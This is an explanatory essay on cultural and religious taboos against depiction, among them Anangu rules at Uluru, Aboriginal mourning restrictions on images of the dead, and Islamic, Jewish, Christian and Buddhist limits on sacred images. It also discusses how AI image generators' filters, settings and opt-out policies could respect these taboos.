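# Taboos on Depiction and How Global Image Generators Should Treat Them

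## What a taboo on depiction restricts, and where an image generator can apply one

Suppose a user asks an AI system for a sharp midday close-up of the north-east face of Uluru, the sandstone rock in central Australia. Anangu, the Aboriginal people who are its traditional owners, believe nobody should make such a picture, because that face holds sacred sites. Most travellers would consider the request ordinary, since Uluru is one of the most photographed landmarks in the country. Parks Australia, the government agency responsible for the surrounding national park, passes on the owners' request that photographers take only wide shots from a distance and avoid the details on the top-left side.

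The Anangu rule is a depiction taboo, which is a community's norm against making, showing, viewing or keeping certain images, whether or not any law backs it. English took the word "taboo" from the Polynesian *tapu*, meaning sacred and therefore restricted, after Captain James Cook visited Tonga in 1777. A tapu could be temporary, and in Māori practice a ceremony could lift it.

Depiction taboos vary. Some Aboriginal families restrict images of the recently dead, many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, and countries disagree about images of children. An image generator is an AI system that produces a picture or video from a written request or an uploaded image. If its developer offers it worldwide, it encounters all of these norms at once, so it needs a default for each. A default is what the system does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for something different.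 According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone, so even a default that rarely applies will affect many pictures.

### Five questions about any norm

"Muslims forbid pictures of Muhammad" or "Aboriginal people forbid pictures of the dead" is too coarse a description for anyone who has to write a rule. Five questions bring out the detail:

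1. What does the norm protect?
2. Which act does it restrict: making, showing, viewing or keeping?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. For how long, and in what settings?
5. Who can grant a waiver, that is, a permission that lifts the restriction and comes from someone the norm recognises as entitled to give it?

The norm at Uluru protects particular features of the rock, and visitors may photograph the rest of the landscape. Parks Australia compares the details at sensitive sites to sacred scripture because they carry culturally important information. Even within the sensitive areas, visitors may photograph plants, animals and people, as long as no rock formation is in the frame.

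The restriction on making pictures follows from a restriction on viewing. Anangu hold that only specific people should view these features, and only in their original location, but a photograph can show them to anyone, anywhere. The medium seems to matter little. Australian government guidelines for filmmakers map the places that nobody should film, photograph or paint, and Parks Australia's *Media Guidelines* (2022) cover any "artwork or likeness" for commercial or public use, as well as footage. The restriction presumably extends to generated pictures too, at least those that reproduce the details accurately.

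The norm applies differently to different people. Under Tjukurpa, the body of law that governs Anangu society and the care of the land, only certain people may view or understand some parts of the landscape. The criteria listed in Parks Australia's (2022) photography brochure include gender and age. All outsiders receive the same simple request. A senior Anangu woman and a tourist could therefore type the same sentence into an image generator but be subject to different rules.

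The request has no end date. Setting matters more than time, because the objection is to seeing the features away from the site. Light also matters, because natural shadows hide the sacred places on the north-east face in the last hour or two before sunset, when Parks Australia recommends that photographers visit.

The question about waivers is the hardest to answer, even for a norm as well documented as this one. Under the Australian government's permit conditions, a permit holder may use images of the north-east face only after the Director, the official in charge of the permits, has approved them. An ordinary permit does not include this approval. In *Information about film and photography at Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park*, Parks Australia asks both permit holders and private visitors to leave the sacred sites out of their pictures. The Director's approval satisfies the permit conditions,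 but because the Director holds a government office, it is a full waiver only if Anangu accept that the Director may give it on their behalf.

### Neighbouring kinds of restriction

Several other rules about pictures can look like depiction taboos, and a developer who confuses them will reach for the wrong remedy.

Hate speech attacks people, but a picture can break a depiction taboo without any hostility. For many Muslims, even a reverent portrait of Muhammad does so. A filter designed to detect contempt will not block such a portrait.

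The person in a picture can waive their own privacy. Foley (2026), in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon*, reported complaints from users of those platforms about "fake photos" that the companies had generated or edited without their consent. The users would have had little to complain about if they had agreed. The rules at Uluru treat privacy and taboo separately. Anyone who wants to photograph Anangu should ask them individually, but no individual's consent permits photography of a sacred site.

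Copyright belongs to whoever made a work or bought the rights to it. A photographer ordinarily owns the copyright in a picture of Uluru, even one that Anangu did not want taken. Communities have tried to address this through the idea of Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), the Australian term for Indigenous peoples' claimed rights over their heritage, knowledge and cultural expressions. Australian law does not recognise ICIP as a legal right, although existing protections cover parts of it, as EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) reported in November. Commercial practice is sometimes stricter than copyright. Getty Images, the stock-photo agency, considers the national park around Uluru unsuitable for its commercial-use content because each such use needs clearance, and it warns customers that a permit to shoot there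 is not a property release.

Legal bans only partly overlap with depiction taboos. National Indigenous Times' *Tourists claim they were threatened with fines for snapping images* reports that breaches of the park's filming and photography rules can bring fines of $5000. Yet a private visitor needs no permit, and much of the official guidance is phrased as a request, though the park's website also describes photography of the sensitive sites as prohibited. The law also restricts some things the taboo does not, since it forbids drones throughout the park, whatever their cameras point at.

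Objecting that a picture is inaccurate is almost the opposite of objecting that it breaks a taboo. If a generator draws Uluru with a waterfall and pine trees, a more accurate picture fixes the problem, but where a taboo protects the details themselves, more accuracy makes the violation worse.

AI-generated religious images can also cause disagreement over who or what made them. In October 2026, a Roman Catholic archbishop in Belarus drew a backlash for blessing an AI-generated icon, according to The Christian Post's *Catholic archbishop stirs debate for blessing AI-generated icon* (2026). Catholics have venerated icons for centuries, so the subject was unobjectionable, and people objected to the maker. A rule about which subjects a generator may draw would not have settled the dispute.

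### Where a generator can apply a norm

A developer or its customers can build a norm into an image generator at five points. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (21 April 2026) describes several of them. In a system card, a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI has since released two newer versions, but it built the safeguards of the first, Images 2.5, on the same foundations.

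A developer can first apply a taboo in the training data, the material from which the model learns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions filters that reduce personal information in this material and classifiers that help keep out explicit content, such as sexual content involving a minor. A developer could in principle remove close-ups of sacred sites in the same way. This would create a universal limit, one that applies everywhere regardless of local custom or the user's wishes, and no waiver could lift it without further training. The limit would also be incomplete, because a user who uploads a photograph of the site for editing supplies the missing detail.

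A generator can next apply a taboo through the model's trained behaviour. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which can reason and search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained the thinking model to "safely transform" a request that would break its policy, so the model draws something acceptable instead of what the user asked for.

A third safeguard checks only the text of the request, before it reaches the image model. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) test the text against OpenAI's policy, and the system refuses requests that fail. This kind of check could easily catch the phrase "north-east face of Uluru", but it would have more trouble with a request that describes the rock without naming it.

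Checks on images can cover some of this. OpenAI uses a separate model, which it calls a safety reasoning model, to inspect any picture the user uploads and the finished picture before the user receives it. To apply a cultural norm, this model would have to recognise what the norm restricts, which is difficult. According to the Australian government guidelines, most sensitive sites at Uluru have signs but some do not. And a community that wants few people to see a place has good reason not to give a software company labelled photographs of it.

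The last place to apply a taboo is in the settings, which the user or the deploying business controls. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes a choice between standard filtering, which seeks to limit certain potentially age-inappropriate content, and a less restrictive level. Neither option concerns culture or religion. Google came closer to a depiction norm with its Imagen models. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes options for businesses to allow people of all ages, allow only adults, or exclude people and faces altogether. A publisher whose readers avoid images of living beings might find the last option useful, but it would exclude ordinary people as well as prophets and still allow animals. Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel* announced that the Imagen models would shut down as early as June 2026. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* documents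 a setting with the same function.

Google Cloud's list of filter categories for its current image models has the same gap. It includes children, celebrities, hate, violence, sexual content and several others, but has no category for religious or cultural norms. The Imagen filters could return a score for "Religion & Belief", but such a score identifies a topic without showing whose rule a picture breaks.

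To test how well these layers work, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Images 2.0 prompts that its staff had designed to produce pictures that violate its policy. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus judgment.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated OpenAI's policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
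| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The thinking model produced far fewer violating pictures, which OpenAI attributes to training it to transform requests. However, the checks caught a smaller share of the violating pictures it did produce. Overall, 99.1% of images in one mode and 99.2% in the other were either acceptable or blocked.

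These figures show very little about depiction taboos. They pool every category of OpenAI's policy (the card gives violence and sexual content as examples) and include no separate result for cultural or religious norms. More fundamentally, the grader assessed whether a picture violated OpenAI's own policy, so a close-up of a sacred site would count as safe unless that policy forbade it.

The September card goes further, with a row labelled "Other (e.g., religious figures)" that is separate from the row for hate. ChatGPT Images 2.0 let through a violating picture in 2.08% of that row's tests. The two Images 2.5 models did so in 1.64% and 1.53%, but the differences are not statistically significant. OpenAI notes that the row also contains religious satire, compromising depictions of real people, attempts to trick the model and image-based requests. Readers therefore can't tell from these rates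 how the system handles a respectful picture of a prophet, or whether OpenAI would consider such a picture a violation.

### Refusing, altering, warning, complying

Whichever layer detects a conflict, the system can respond in four ways, and the request for Uluru at midday illustrates each.

An image generator can apply a taboo by refusing a request, but refusals differ in how much they explain. According to Google Cloud, a model's own refusal usually includes a reason in text, whereas a safety filter returns a code to the business's software. OpenAI advises most businesses to keep the message to the end user generic. A user who unknowingly requested an image that the Anangu norm restricts would not learn about the norm from such a message.

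An image generator can alter the picture. Parks Australia advises photographers to take a wide view of Uluru shortly before sunset with the sacred places in shadow, or to have a tree, sand dune or camel in front of them. A picture altered in one of these ways would therefore respect the norm and still show the user Uluru. Few taboos allow such a convenient compromise. Altering the picture is also less honest if the user isn't told that it departs from the request.

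An image generator can deliver the picture with a warning. This suits a norm about viewing, where the people concerned want the chance to look away. A warning doesn't satisfy a norm against making the image, because the image has already been made. At Uluru, the objection is to anyone seeing the details away from the site, so a warning would be close to useless.

The generator can instead draw what the user asked for. This is the right response when the user holds a valid waiver, but a generator that receives only a typed sentence cannot verify the waiver. The generator also complies when no layer contains the norm.

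## Names and images of the dead

Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities restrict the names, voices and images of people who have recently died. Unlike the Anangu request about the north-east face of Uluru, which has no end date, these restrictions usually end, and the family normally decides when. A singer's portrait can be welcome during their life, distressing after their death and welcome again once the restriction ends, so a developer can't handle this with a fixed rule.

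### What the restrictions protect

One reason people in some communities don't say a dead person's name is to avoid calling the spirit back into this world, according to Media Diversity Australia's handbook for journalists, *Reporting on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples and Issues* (2018).

Images can also endanger the living. *Potent images* (Deger 2006) describes how people respond to this danger in Gapuwiyak, a Yolngu settlement in Australia's tropical north that Deger first visited as an anthropologist in the early 1990s. People told her that after a death they should destroy every photograph, film and recording of the person, or wrap them and put them out of sight. The images had become *dhuyu*, which means restricted and charged with ancestral presence. The most direct explanation she got of the danger was that someone who looked might get sick.

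Grief is another concern. ACTCOSS's *Aboriginal and/or Torres Strait Islander ‘warning’* (2016), a guide from a community-services council in Canberra, warns that an image of a dead person can deeply distress relatives and others close to them. For some peoples, particularly in the north, the person's written name, artwork or recorded music can cause the same distress.

Close relatives often have the strictest duties. WSU News reported that among the Warumungu of central Australia, family members do not view images of dead relatives. Other people help them keep the rule. In Artlink's *Kumantji and the contemporary curator*, a curator who began working with artists at Papunya, in the central desert, in 1977 recalls a younger man going through the curator's photographs after a death and either destroying the print or cutting out the dead person's shape. The people who brought news of a death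 never came from the immediate family, and they made sure that close relatives would not see the face or hear the name.

On this account, an outsider's main duty is to keep the image away from the family. A picture that a stranger generates and deletes would do little harm, but one that spreads on social media could do a great deal. The Yolngu account is harder to apply to generated images. People in Gapuwiyak treated a photograph as if it kept a trace of the person who had stood before the camera. A generated portrait is made without the person in front of a camera, and only Yolngu can say whether it carries the same danger.

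### How long they last, and how families lift them

Mourning protocols vary among these communities. Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Guidelines* (2026), written for Australia's commercial stations, say mourning can last weeks, months or years and tell broadcasters not to assume how long it will be. Media Diversity Australia adds that some restrictions are indefinite. The Papunya curator found that people conscientiously avoided a dead person's name for about two years, and that those closest to the person avoided it longest. In Gapuwiyak, restrictions on images generally lasted several years, depending on the person's age and importance.

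Practice also varies by region. The curator observed that people had stopped avoiding the names of the dead in the south-east and extreme west of the country, where colonisation had systematically destroyed Aboriginal culture. *Return* (2010), an article about photographic archives, criticises cultural protocols for relying heavily on depictions of "remote" northern communities and for treating fluid practices as fixed. In southern Australia, where colonisation separated many families, old photographs can help people find missing relatives. A generator that refused every picture of a dead Aboriginal person would apply a norm from some communities to others that may want the opposite.

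Families lift restrictions in several ways. When the Yolngu musician Gurrumul died in 2017, his family asked the media to call him Dr G Yunupingu and to withhold his image until they gave permission. In a second statement, they allowed the use of his name and image after the final funeral ceremony so that his legacy would continue to inspire people. Because the permission depended on the ceremony, nobody could have calculated when it would begin from the date of death.

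A person can also decide while alive how their name and image may be used after death. Rhoda Roberts, a Widjabul Wieybal woman and arts leader, died on 21 March 2026. In its *Media Guidelines and Cultural Protocols* (2026), the public broadcaster SBS told other media that it and its Indigenous channel, NITV, had obtained permission to use her name, voice and image, in line with her wishes. They continued to consult her family and community.

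However, people's advance wishes are not always followed. The Papunya curator interviewed seven painters for an exhibition in 1989, and all of them wanted their portraits kept with their work after they died. But in South Australia, a Ngarrindjeri man built a traditional bark canoe and asked for personal credit, and when he died shortly afterwards, in 1992, images of him at work were removed from the display. A relative later opposed their publication in a magazine. The curator thought these actions were meant respectfully but went against the man's wishes. Signed consent from the dead person would therefore be good evidence for a generator, but the family might not treat it as final.

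### Change within a generation

Eric Michaels, who studied the effects of television on a remote Aboriginal community, wrote a primer of restrictions on picture-taking. AustLit, a database of Australian writing, lists it in his book *Bad Aboriginal Art*. Such a guide can go out of date within a generation. Ten years after Deger's first visit to Gapuwiyak, one of the first things people wanted after a death was to see photographs of the person. They copied and exchanged pictures among the extended family even before the funeral, and later framed them or taped them to mobile phones. Some elderly people disapproved, and the others took great care to keep the images out of their sight. The dead person's name was still strictly taboo.

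Deger connects the change partly with the arrival of computers, scanners and printers in a place where people had once relied on outsiders for copies. She does not think the old ideas about images simply disappeared. People still worried about trimming a portrait to fit its frame, and a daughter might press her dead mother's photograph to her stomach to affirm the bond between them. Parents used these pictures to teach small children to recognise dead relatives, whose spirits might appear to them.

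Gurrumul's family restricted images eleven years after Deger presented her paper, so Yolngu families have not all abandoned the practice. Relatives may want to share photographs among themselves but not want strangers to broadcast them, or families may differ. In either case, a developer who read only the older accounts would be too strict about private family use, and one who read only Deger's later findings might be too relaxed about publication.

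### How broadcasters and archives respond

Journalists are usually advised to ask the family or community for permission. Media Diversity Australia's handbook recommends getting it in writing and suggests leaving the person's name out of the first approach. If a journalist can't establish the local practice before a deadline, the handbook advises leaving out the first name, image and voice until the family agrees. Permission usually covers only the outlet that applied for it, but SBS's guidelines on Roberts allowed all media to use her name, voice and image, and offered a selection of approved photographs.

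In the Western Desert, people avoid a dead person's name by replacing it with a substitute such as Kunmanara. According to the glossary of Ara Irititja, the digital archive of the Pitjantjatjara and Yankunytjatjara people, if a man called Jack dies, living people called Jack or Jackie also become Kunmanara, and even a car jack gets another word. A filter that searches requests for a dead person's name would miss requests that use the substitute, but adding "Kunmanara" to the filter would also catch requests about living people.

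When someone dies, Ara Irititja keeps the original name in its written records but moves images and recordings of the person into a category called "Sorrow". The archive learns of recent deaths from the local health service and the project team's community contacts. The material stays closed until all the family members tell the archive that they approve of reopening it. This arrangement works because the archive learns of both the death and the family's decision.

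Mukurtu, an archive system that began with the Warumungu, goes further in matching images to viewers. *A Community of Relations* (Christen, Merrill and Wynne, 2017) traces it to a 2002 visit to the National Archives in Darwin, where Warumungu people found that images of the dead were online without warnings. They launched their own archive in 2007. Whoever uploads an item has to consider which families may see it, whether it is for men or women only, which country (the land a group belongs to) it relates to, whether it is sacred, and whether anyone in it has died. Users enter their gender, kin group, parents' families and parents' country, and each receives the status of community member, traditional owner or elder. The software uses these profiles to filter searches, so the same search can show two relatives different pictures. As Northeastern University Library explains, the family decides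 how long a dead person's images stay out of circulation.

Mukurtu is now free, open-source software that communities elsewhere can adapt to their own rules. A public image generator couldn't easily copy it, because Mukurtu relies on people who know the community's relationships to describe each item, and on profiles that place each user within those relationships. A generator usually has only a one-sentence prompt from a user it has no profile for, and no one can describe the image before the generator makes it.

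### What a general warning achieves

In the 1990s, broadcasters began placing warnings before Indigenous content. A typical warning tells Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people that a program may contain images or voices of people who have died. It lets viewers look away, and it also covers deaths after publication, which producers cannot anticipate.

Viewers can't tell from the words "may contain" whether the person shown is their sister or a stranger from the other side of the continent. A warning also doesn't replace permission. ACTCOSS notes that a family may still ask an organisation to take down a photograph. The media had permission to use images of Roberts, but SBS still asked for warnings, which helped individual viewers decide whether to look.

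A warning on an image generator would mostly reach people who don't need it. A user who asks for a portrait of a dead singer usually knows who is in it. Relatives are more likely to see the picture later, on another website, after someone has reposted it without the warning. A notice inside the picture would stay with it longer, though anyone could crop it out.

### A death, a restriction and a permission

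An invented example shows how timing makes simple safeguards fail. A well-known singer from a northern community dies on 10 March 2025. Two days later, her family asks everyone to stop using her first name and image. Fourteen months later, on 12 May 2026, the family permits both again and allows new pictures as well as old photographs.

One developer relies on a model whose training data ends in December 2024. Another uses a similar model but on 1 April 2025 adds her name to a blocklist of names the system refuses, and never revises the list.

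| Period | Family's wish | Old training data only | Fixed blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 31 March 2025 | No images | Draws her: wrong | Draws her, as the list has no entry yet: wrong |
| 1 April 2025 to 11 May 2026 | No images | Draws her: wrong | Refuses: right |
| From 12 May 2026 | Images permitted | Draws her: right, by luck | Refuses: wrong |

Newer training data wouldn't solve the problem. A model trained on material up to December 2025 might have learned about the restriction, but it would then keep applying it after the family had lifted it. An automatic expiry date would be little better, because no standard period exists. A message refusing to draw the singer would also break the family's request if it included her name.

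To get each period right, the system would need a record of the person's identity, including any substitute name, and of her death. It would also need the family's current wishes, the date of their latest statement, which of her name, voice, image, artwork and music those wishes cover, and the scope of any permission. The permission for Roberts was to "use and reproduce" her name, voice and image, and an editor could reasonably doubt that this covers a synthetic video in which she says something new.

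A model that searches the web before drawing a famous person might find a statement from the family, but most families never issue one. A generator is unlikely to know what a private person looked like, so users would typically upload a photograph, and the system could not tell a grieving daughter from a stranger. Ara Irititja solves this with local health records, but few communities would want to send a list of their recent dead to a software company. For private people, the practical safeguard is probably to ask users about their relationship to the person and the family's wishes, and to accept that some will lie.

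### Invented people and old photographs

The mourning restrictions apply to real people. An invented Indigenous person has not died and has no relatives to grieve, so getting a family's permission or adding a warning about the dead would not resolve complaints about pictures of such people.

In March 2025 the National Indigenous Times reported that Adobe's stock-image service hosted AI-generated pictures labelled "Indigenous Australians" that did not resemble Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Some showed body markings that had no cultural meaning. Okely explains in *The problem with AI generated images*, written for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, that each language group has its own markings, that these can hold sacred knowledge, and that strict rules govern who may design and apply them. Adobe replied that its stock library reflects its contributors' creative vision and that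 nobody should interpret it as factual. This defence is weak because customers search a stock library by its labels, and these pictures were labelled as showing Indigenous Australians.

In *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures*, McMullan and Stasiuk (2025) describe an image generator that gave an elderly First Nations man a traditional Papuan headdress. They attribute such errors to training data that doesn't necessarily record which language group an image comes from. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, and a model that learns images from all these language groups as one category blends them.

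The complaint therefore concerns both misrepresentation and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP). As at Uluru, more accuracy could make matters worse, because reproducing a particular group's real markings without its consent would be a more serious ICIP breach than generating meaningless ones. A developer can avoid both problems by leaving ceremonial markings out unless the group concerned has agreed to their use. Okely points out that copyright offers the groups little help, because it generally expires 70 years after an author's death and many designs are far older. The Australian government has formed an expert working group to prepare separate ICIP legislation.

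An invented person can also mislead without any markings. "Jarren", an AI-generated Aboriginal man, presents wildlife videos on accounts called "Bush Legend", which had nearly 200,000 followers in January 2026. In *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, Guenzler (2026) reported that many followers appeared to think he was real. His creator is a South African man living in New Zealand. Te Ao Māori News emphasises in *No mob, no country* (2026) that Jarren has no mob (his people), Elders, aunties or cousins. Nobody can grant a waiver on his behalf, and nobody in a community can hold him to account for what he says about it. A clear label would correct the belief that he exists, but it would not answer the objection that an outsider profits from an Aboriginal identity.

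Historical photographs combine the two problems. The people in them were real, but many died so long ago that mourning is over. Their descendants may treasure a picture without wanting it to move or speak. Deger found that Yolngu watched videos of the dead far less often than they looked at photographs, which were portable and still. A tool that animates a portrait has to invent expressions and gestures, and one that colourises it may have to guess the colours of body paint, so a picture of a real ancestor can acquire the same false details as a picture of an invented one.

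Some old photographs are still unsuitable for public use. Ara Irititja restricts images of ceremonies to senior men or senior women, and keeps a separate "Sensitive" category that includes funerals, some nudity that people once accepted, and scenes of extreme poverty. When someone asks to animate an old photograph, the first question is who may see the original, and the next is whether the family would like the result.

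### Uses of AI that communities want

Some communities want AI to help them recover their own heritage. In *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* (2026), Elizabeth Vaughan, a researcher, and Francis Woolagoodja, a Dambimangari Traditional Owner from the Kimberley in Western Australia, describe such a project. They object to the assumption that ancient cultures must be static and can't adapt to AI. Woolagoodja's grandfather had made records with anthropologists, linguists and filmmakers, which are now held in institutions thousands of kilometres from the community. Vaughan and Woolagoodja used Anthropic's model Claude to decipher handwriting in old field notebooks, compare genealogies across sources and organise hundreds of scans, which took hours instead of the usual months.

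They benefited more from restricting the model to published research, verified archives and records the community had approved, which let them ask about Wororra culture in plain language and get answers from material they trusted. They still consider general-purpose AI unsuitable for the community's wider use, because it can present guesses as facts and doesn't account for how gender, age or ceremonial authority may restrict access to knowledge. They are developing a concept for a closed system that the community would govern.

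This work concerned text and records, so it gives no direct evidence about generated pictures, but the same arrangement could still suit them. A family could restore a damaged portrait inside a system whose managers know the relatives and can ask them, which removes most of the guesswork in the singer's case.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the Sora opt-out

Outside Australia, the best-known dispute over AI images of a dead person concerned Sora, OpenAI's video app. OpenAI released the app with its Sora 2 model on 30 September 2025, and users soon shared realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr., the American civil rights leader, stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* reported that other videos showed him saying racist things. Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that his daughter, Bernice A. King,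 complained that users were treating his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way.

On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on videos of him. The company cited strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but accepted that estates should ultimately have control. It would let "authorized representatives or estate owners" ask it to keep a person's likeness out of Sora's cameos. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami Law Review article, points out that Sora still allowed depictions of other dead celebrities. OpenAI's default was therefore to allow depictions of the dead until someone entitled to object did so.

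King died in 1968, and his daughter objected to demeaning videos, so a filter for mockery could have addressed much of her complaint. That filter would not be enough for a mourning restriction, because a family in mourning may object to even the most respectful portrait and may welcome the same portrait a year later.

The opt-out also depended on someone holding legal authority over the dead person's likeness. King has an incorporated estate, but many people leave no organised estate, and an executor need not be the person the kin would choose to speak. Ara Irititja waits for all the family members, while Media Diversity Australia directs journalists to the family or the community's elders. On a strict reading of OpenAI's wording, no relative or elder could make a request without legal papers.

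A broader reading of "authorized representatives" could include a relative the family had chosen, with confirmation from an art centre, a land council or an Indigenous broadcaster. NITV had a similar role after Roberts's death, when it broadcast her funeral at her family's request and SBS passed the terms of use to other media. The relatives would still have to learn that the product existed, find the form and write down a name they might be avoiding, all in the first weeks of mourning. It would therefore help if an organisation could file the request for them, even where nobody disputed their authority.

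Relatives may also disagree with each other, and a stranger may pretend to be one. For private people and recent deaths, the best rule seems to be to pause images of the person temporarily when any credible relative asks. If the pause is a mistake, users go a few weeks without pictures of one person, whereas a mourner can't unsee an image. The case for this rule is weaker for politicians because their supporters could use it to suppress satire, so a company has good reason to ask for more proof.

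The Sora policy did not last long enough to show how OpenAI would have handled such requests. In March 2026 the company announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the service that let other businesses use the model.

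The opt-out's wording covered Sora's cameos but not OpenAI's other products. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now directs visitors to image creation in ChatGPT, where a family that had opted out of Sora might have to ask again. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported a plan to bring the video model back. If that happened, it would be unclear whether the earlier requests still count.

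## Religious limits on images of God, prophets and gurus

A grieving family can usually lift its restriction on pictures of a dead relative, but nobody can lift the one on pictures of Muhammad, who died in 632. Objections to pictures of him have grown stronger over the past century.

Such limits are a form of aniconism, the avoidance of images of a god, holy persons or living beings within a religious tradition. Iconoclasm is the destruction of images, and a believer can approve of one without practising the other. Erduman-Çalış's *DU SOLLST DIR (K)EIN BILD MACHEN?!*, a slide lecture for the Museum of Islamic Art in Berlin, includes a late sixteenth-century Iranian miniature of Muhammad and his son-in-law Ali clearing idols from the Kaaba, the shrine at Mecca. The painter honoured an act of iconoclasm with a picture that an aniconic Muslim would avoid. Some iconoclasts have motives that have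 little to do with doctrine. According to Smarthistory's *Images of the Prophet Muhammad*, the people who dynamited the Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan and wrecked the monuments of Palmyra in Syria shrewdly planned the destruction to outrage foreign media and museums.

Mockery raises a separate objection. The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten published cartoons of Muhammad in 2005, and the French magazine Charlie Hebdo did so in 2011 and 2012. Christie, in *Images of Muhammad*, judges that the obvious intention to insult offended protesters much more than the depiction itself. It made things worse that Jyllands-Posten had rejected a cartoon of Jesus in 2003 because it might offend Christians. An image generator could answer this complaint by treating insults to every religion alike.

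### Judaism, Christianity and Buddhism

Jews and Christians share the biblical commandment against making a "graven image" but interpret it very differently. Jewish authorities have consistently rejected images of God but disagreed about human figures, worrying most about sculpture. In the third century, painters covered the walls of a synagogue at Dura-Europos, in Syria, with biblical scenes in which God appears only as a hand. Around 1300, the illustrator of a German Passover book, the Birds' Head Haggadah, gave most of the Jewish characters birds' heads, perhaps to avoid drawing human faces.

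Byzantine emperors twice suppressed Christian icons in the eighth and ninth centuries. The Second Council of Nicaea approved the veneration of icons in 787, reasoning that the honour paid to an image passes to the person it represents. Defenders of icons also argued that God had made himself visible by becoming human in Jesus. Some Protestants reject these arguments. The Westminster Larger Catechism, which English and Scottish Calvinists drew up in the 1640s, forbids any representation of any person of the Trinity, and strict Presbyterians still apply this to pictures of Jesus. An image generator that followed this rule would refuse to draw a nativity scene, and most Christians would not understand why.

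More Christians worry about irreverence than about depiction itself. *Seeing The Words* (2025) presents 7,116 biblical images from nine generators. It also reproduces an Amsterdam boxing club's advertisement showing a generated Jesus lifting weights, and asks whether such uses have ethical limits.

Early Buddhist sculptors in India often marked the Buddha's presence with footprints, an empty throne or a tree. Historians long took this as evidence of a rule against showing him, but the art historian Susan Huntington has argued that many of these carvings show pilgrims at sacred sites rather than scenes from his life that leave him out. Later Buddhists made enormous numbers of statues of him, and Buddhist objections today mostly concern disrespect. In 2015 a court in Myanmar, where images of the Buddha are common, jailed a bar manager and two colleagues over an advertisement that showed him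 wearing headphones.

### What Islamic sources and jurists have held

The Quran repeatedly condemns idol worship but, as Christie points out, contains no explicit ban on depicting living things. The stricter position rests on the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. In one report, God will command image-makers on the Day of Judgement to bring their creations to life, which they cannot do. In another, angels do not enter a house that contains pictures. A third report is more permissive. Muhammad objected to a curtain with figures on it, so his wife Aisha cut it up for cushions, which he used.

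These reports suggest two separate worries. The first is that people will worship the picture, which depends partly on where it is, since people don't venerate a cushion they sit on. The second is that the maker imitates God, who alone gives life. This worry is much broader because it applies to making any picture of a person or animal, even if nobody ever sees it. Muslims have long debated how widely to apply the reports.

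Medieval Muslim jurists paid close attention to how images were used. Ibn Qudama, an influential Sunni theologian who died in 1223, discussed images among the things a guest might object to at a wedding, and concluded that their legality depended on what they showed and where they were. Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328 and whose writings inspire today's ultraconservative Salafi movement, warned against using images to seek favours from God or the intercession of saints. Muhammad Abduh, Egypt's reformist chief jurist, who died in 1905, considered pictures a valuable means of preserving knowledge as long as nobody worshipped them.

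The art historian Christiane Gruber, author of *The Praiseworthy One* (2018), a history of Muhammad in Islamic texts and images, argues that the idea that Islam has always banned pictures of him is modern. Before the nineteenth century, most pictures of Muhammad were in luxury manuscripts that few people saw. Printing and film brought such pictures to a mass public, and clerics responded with rulings. In 1926 scholars at al-Azhar, the leading Sunni university in Cairo, banned a film about Muhammad that Turkey's secular government had financed. Saudi funding later spread stricter views, and the Danish cartoons made the issue more urgent.

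Gruber's history shows that Islam has not always forbidden these images, but it is weaker evidence that earlier jurists approved of them, because they may have had little reason to rule on pictures that hardly anyone saw. A norm's age also does not show how much it matters to the people who hold it now. A Muslim who objects to portraits of Muhammad because of a ruling from 2006 may be just as distressed by them as one whose family has avoided them for centuries.

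### Faces shown and faces veiled

Muslim artists painted Muhammad hundreds of times over several centuries. They put these pictures in histories, biographies and poems, and kept them out of mosques and copies of the Quran. Smarthistory notes that a reader would have held the book and seen each picture surrounded by text, so the paintings were for instruction, not worship.

The earliest surviving images of Muhammad, from the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, show his face. A copy of the *Compendium of Chronicles*, made in Iran around 1306–14, shows him receiving the first revelation from the angel Gabriel in the hills outside Mecca. From the early sixteenth century, painters increasingly covered his face with a white veil and surrounded him with flames. Smarthistory, drawing on Gruber's work, explains that the veil may have helped viewers to perceive him spiritually without being distracted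 by a visible form, while the flames represented God's light. Christie reads the veiled Prophet as an "everyman" whom any believer can try to emulate. He also observes that in a Persian painting from about 1575 the angels around the veiled Muhammad have bare faces, so the painter was not avoiding faces in general.

Some artists used words instead of depicting the body. The Ottoman calligrapher Hafız Osman (1642–1698) wrote a *hilye*, a description of Muhammad's appearance and character that people could display where a Christian might hang a portrait. A *hilye* is an unusually good alternative for an image generator to offer, provided it gets the Arabic right.

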